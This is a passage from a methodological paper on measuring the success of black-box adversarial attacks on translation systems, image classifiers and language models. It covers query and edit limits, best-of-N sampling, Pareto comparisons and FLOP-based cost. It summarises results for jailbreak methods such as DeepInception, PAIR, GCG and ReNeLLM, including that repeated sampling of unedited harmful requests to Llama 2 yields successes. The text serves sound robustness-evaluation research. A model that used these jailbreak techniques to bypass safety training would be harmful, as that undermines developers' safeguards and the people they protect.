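Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a larger reversal in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They compared DeepInception, which hides a request in a science-fiction story, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. On one model, the rewriting attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher than DeepInception's when rewriting could get up to 25 responses and DeepInception got one. It was 50 points lower when each attack could get at most five. The change also cut rewriting from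 five separate searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

A comparison can also mislead when one attack has access that the other lacks. Suya and colleagues re-examined ODS-RGF, an attack on image classifiers that its creators had compared with the older Square Attack. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average and Square Attack 2,317, but only ODS-RGF used surrogate models. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. They first tried examples prepared on those models, then ran Square Attack only on the images where these failed. The average fell to 117 queries, with a success rate of 100% against 97.7% for ODS-RGF. The comparison of TransFool with WSLS has the same weakness, since only TransFool had a surrogate.

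An attack's stopping rule affects both the number of queries and the number of edits. Suppose attack A breaks the first sentence with four edits after 20 queries, then restores the original words one at a time and finds that two of the edits were unnecessary. It now has an example with two edits after 24 queries. If it had stopped at its first success, it would have recorded four edits and 20 queries. An evaluator who wants the success rate at every combination of query and edit limits should keep both results, because they count as successes under different limits.

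It is hard to know when to stop an attack prepared on a surrogate. In tests on image classifiers, Suya and colleagues found that nearly all examples fooled the surrogates almost immediately, while success against the target kept rising. One attack's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when they ran it longer. But against a target trained to resist attacks, success peaked after about ten rounds, even though the attack kept improving on the surrogates. Researchers should therefore state when each attack stopped, even if the extra rounds made no queries to the target.

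### Taking the best of many tries

If an attack submits many candidates and keeps the best, its success rate applies to the whole batch, so it can be high even when each candidate rarely works.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare this problem to a medical trial. A new treatment isn't shown to be better just because more patients survive for two years with it than survive for three years with the old one. Comparing the best of many attempts by one attack with a single attempt by another is a similar mistake. Testing more sentences doesn't fix it, because the two rates measure different things.

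Repeated tries can even produce successes without any edit. Nguyen and colleagues submitted 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 in their original wording. With one response per request, their stricter automatic judge counted no successes, so ASR(1, 0) was 0%. With 100 responses per request, it counted a success for half of the requests, so ASR(100, 0) was 50%.

If a translation system picks tokens partly at random, repeated queries could break a translation without any edits. An evaluator can check for this by submitting each original sentence as many times as the attack is allowed to submit edited ones. If this breaks 20% of the translations and the attack breaks 30%, the edits probably explain only part of the attack's success.

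The opposite choice is to make each example pass several tests. *The Great Pretender* (2026) writes the success rate as a function of the number of repeat evaluations and warns that it can drop sharply as that number rises from one to ten. For instance, an adversarial sentence that produces a bad translation 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of passing ten tests in a row (0.8¹⁰). Two researchers could therefore report very different success rates for the same sentences, so they need to say how many tests each sentence had to pass.

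### Averages that hide the hard sentences

Suppose an attack breaks 95 sentences after 10 queries each and five more after 1,000 each. The average is 59.5 queries, though no sentence took close to that many. With a limit of 50 queries, the attack would still break 95% of the sentences. Another attack that always takes 60 queries has almost the same average but would break none within that limit. The median shows the difference, since it is 10 queries for the first attack and 60 for the second.

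A success rate for a single try can also mislead. Suppose every sentence has a 10% chance of breaking on each try in one system, while in another, 10% of sentences always break and the rest never do. Both systems have a success rate of 10% after one try. After 20 independent tries, the rate is 88% for the first system and still 10% for the second.

Real systems can shift between these patterns while the average barely changes. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature of a language model, a setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. The average success rate for a single response stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the distribution of success rates across prompts changed considerably.

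*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) suggests reporting the number of tries an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate, which it calls Budget@τ. For a rate of 80%, this is 16 tries on the first imaginary system, while no number of tries is enough on the second. The paper predicts Budget@τ from a few tries per request, which saves queries. Its predictions underestimated the success rate more often than they overestimated it, and underestimates are more dangerous for a system's developer.

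### A low success rate may only reflect a low limit

Neither attack in the five-sentence example succeeds when limited to 50 queries and two edits. The system still isn't robust, because A breaks all five sentences when the edit limit is removed and B breaks four when the query limit is removed.

The size limit can greatly affect the success rate of image attacks. This limit is often the most that any pixel may change, on a scale of 255 brightness levels. *BlackboxBench* (2023) reports that one attack, Parsimonious Attack, succeeded 27% of the time with a limit of one level and 100% of the time with a limit of 32.

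A defence can also appear to work only because the evaluator set a low limit on the size of the attacker's changes. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which researchers trained classifiers on images with small changes. The training seemed to help, but an attacker could get around it by doubling the size of the changes. Training on larger changes gave better protection.

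A fall in the success rate at a fixed limit is better evidence that a defence works. Djilani and colleagues allowed changes of at most four brightness levels. The success rate of LGV, a strong surrogate-based attack, dropped from 87% on an undefended classifier to 2% on one with a defence from 2020. The defence almost always stops LGV at that limit, though a different attack might still succeed.

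An evaluator can also check whether success is still rising at the highest limit tested. If the rate is 10% after 50 queries, 20% after 100 and 40% after 200, the attack probably needs more queries. If it stays at 10%, more queries are unlikely to help, though a different attack may do much better. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on the language model Qwen3-4B, each with ten steps. GCG, which uses the model's gradients, succeeded on 36% of requests, while PAIR, which uses a second model to rewrite the prompt, succeeded on 98%.

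### Comparing attacks without weighing the costs

An evaluator can use a Pareto comparison to avoid deciding how to weigh queries against edits. One attack dominates another if it reaches the same success rate with no more queries or edits, and fewer of at least one. The table gives the lowest pairs of query and edit limits at which each attack in the five-sentence example reaches a given success rate.

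| Success rate | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25 queries, 5 edits; or 30 queries, 4 edits | 350 queries, 2 edits; or 500 queries, 1 edit |
| 60% | 30 queries, 5 edits | 500 queries, 2 edits |
| 80% | 40 queries, 6 edits; or 45 queries, 5 edits | 700 queries, 2 edits |
| 100% | 45 queries, 6 edits | Never |

At an 80% success rate, neither attack dominates, because A needs fewer queries and B needs fewer edits. B would dominate a third attack that needed 900 queries and three edits, so nobody would have a reason to choose that attack over B at that success rate, based on queries and edits.

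He and colleagues make this kind of comparison for both queries to the target and queries to the language model that writes the prompts. Six of the attacks that use such a model reached a 60% success rate on the small Llama model within 100 target queries, but only three reached 90%. ReNeLLM generally needed the fewest target queries but made many queries to its prompt-writing model. PAIR needed more target queries and far fewer of the other kind. No attack needed the fewest queries of both kinds at every success rate.

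A Pareto comparison can rule out bad choices, but it often leaves several attacks that nobody can rank without knowing what the attacker values.

### How many queries is an edit worth?

To rank the remaining attacks, an evaluator can combine both costs:

cost = q + λd

Here λ is the number of extra queries the attacker would make to avoid one edit. At an 80% success rate, attack A costs 45 + 5λ with its five-edit option, and attack B costs 700 + 2λ. These are equal when

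3λ = 655, so λ ≈ 218

A is cheaper if avoiding an edit is worth fewer than 218 queries, and B is cheaper if it is worth more. (A's other option, with 40 queries and six edits, is better only when λ is below 5.)

No single value of λ suits everyone who might run these attacks. For a 120-character sentence, 218 queries to Google would cost about 50 cents. Someone trying to get an altered message past a careful reader might pay that to avoid changing another word, but someone with a strict daily quota might not have 218 queries to spare. A developer testing their own system pays little for queries and may want the smallest edit that causes a failure, while someone building a difficult test set may not care about the size of the edit at all.

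The formula also gives every edit the same weight. A reader may overlook two odd words in a sentence but become suspicious at the third, so the third edit should count for far more than the others. Firm limits cause a similar problem. If the provider blocks an account after 500 queries, attack B can't reach an 80% success rate, but the formula still gives it a cost.

### One number or the whole surface?

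Researchers need a single number to tune an attack's settings automatically, and 20 numbers are easier for readers to compare than 20 surfaces. Ehghaghi and colleagues make a more substantial argument, which is that computer security analysts often judge a system by the work needed to break it, but a success rate at a fixed query limit treats every query as taking the same amount of work. They measure an attack's computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network, and include running the target, the attacker's own models and the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded.

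Plotting the success rate against the average number of FLOPs shows how many an attack needs to reach 50%. On one language model, GCG and a simple template attack called JailBroken both reached 100% within ten steps, but GCG needed 59 trillion FLOPs to reach 50%, while JailBroken needed 9 trillion. The success rate after ten steps would make the attacks look equally good, although GCG takes more than six times as much computation to reach 50%.

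He and colleagues object to combining queries and computation into a single FLOP count. An attacker usually can't find out how many FLOPs a closed commercial system uses, but can count queries exactly. Queries to the target can also trigger rate limits or get an account suspended, unlike computation on the attacker's own machine. Two attacks with the same number of FLOPs may therefore carry very different risks of detection.

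This objection is stronger for commercial translation services than for a developer's own system, where computation may be the main cost. Even there, the choice of unit matters, because Suya and colleagues found that attacks can rank differently by rounds and by running time. FLOPs could replace queries as a measure of effort, but they don't measure how much of the sentence changed, so an evaluator would still have to report edits separately.

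Any summary of the curve also loses some of its shape. Ehghaghi and colleagues used PAIR to compare Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. The attack succeeded less often on the original model when it used little computation, but less often on the safety-trained one when it used more. It needed more computation to reach 50% success on the safety-trained model (45 trillion FLOPs against 31 trillion), but a reader can't tell from those two figures that the curves cross.

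Averaging over many limits seems to avoid choosing any one of them. López-Ibáñez and colleagues show that the area under their function measures how well a program does over its whole run, without a preset target. For translation attacks, the equivalent is the average height of the surface up to some largest query limit Q and edit limit D:

V = (1/(Q·D)) Σ ∫ ASR(q, d) dq

with the sum over d from 1 to D and the integral over q from 0 to Q. In the five-sentence example, with Q = 1,000 and D = 6, attack B has the higher average (0.40 against 0.36). Raising D to 10 gives A the lead, 0.60 to 0.41. Neither attack ever makes more than six edits, so the extra limits add no new results. They only give more weight to the part of the surface where A does well.

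This strengthens the case for publishing the surface, especially because it takes little extra work. The evaluator already has the query count and edit distance for each sentence, and can release them in a small file so that readers can apply their own limits or their own value of λ. López-Ibáñez and colleagues computed their version of the surface for 1,295 datasets in 432 seconds on a single processor.

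Reporting success rates across all query and edit limits gives researchers more freedom to highlight the limits where their attack wins, so they should choose the main comparison points before running the experiment. They also need to test enough sentences. With only five, each sentence changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. Even with 200, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so one attack may appear to overtake another by chance.

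### A minimal report

The table below presents the five-sentence example so that it can be compared fairly with other results. Any settings the example didn't specify are made up. A real report would also include the target system, the test date, the sentences used and a source similarity score for the successful examples, and would specify whether the query count includes the original translation.

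| Item | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | BLEU score falls by more than half | Same |
| Access | Translations only, no surrogate | Same |
| One-off queries | 0 | 0 |
| Limits per sentence | 1,000 queries, any number of edits | Same |
| Stopping rule | First success | Same |
| Tests each example must pass | 1 | 1 |
| Success within 50 queries and 2 word edits | 0% | 0% |
| Success within 50 queries, any edits | 100% | 0% |
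| Success within 1,000 queries and 2 word edits | 0% | 80% |
| Success within 1,000 queries, any edits | 100% | 80% |
| Queries per sentence, including failures: median (range) | 30 (20–45) | 500 (300–1,000) |
| Total queries divided by successes | 32 | 713 |
| Word edits in successful examples: median (range) | 5 (4–6) | 1.5 (1–2) |
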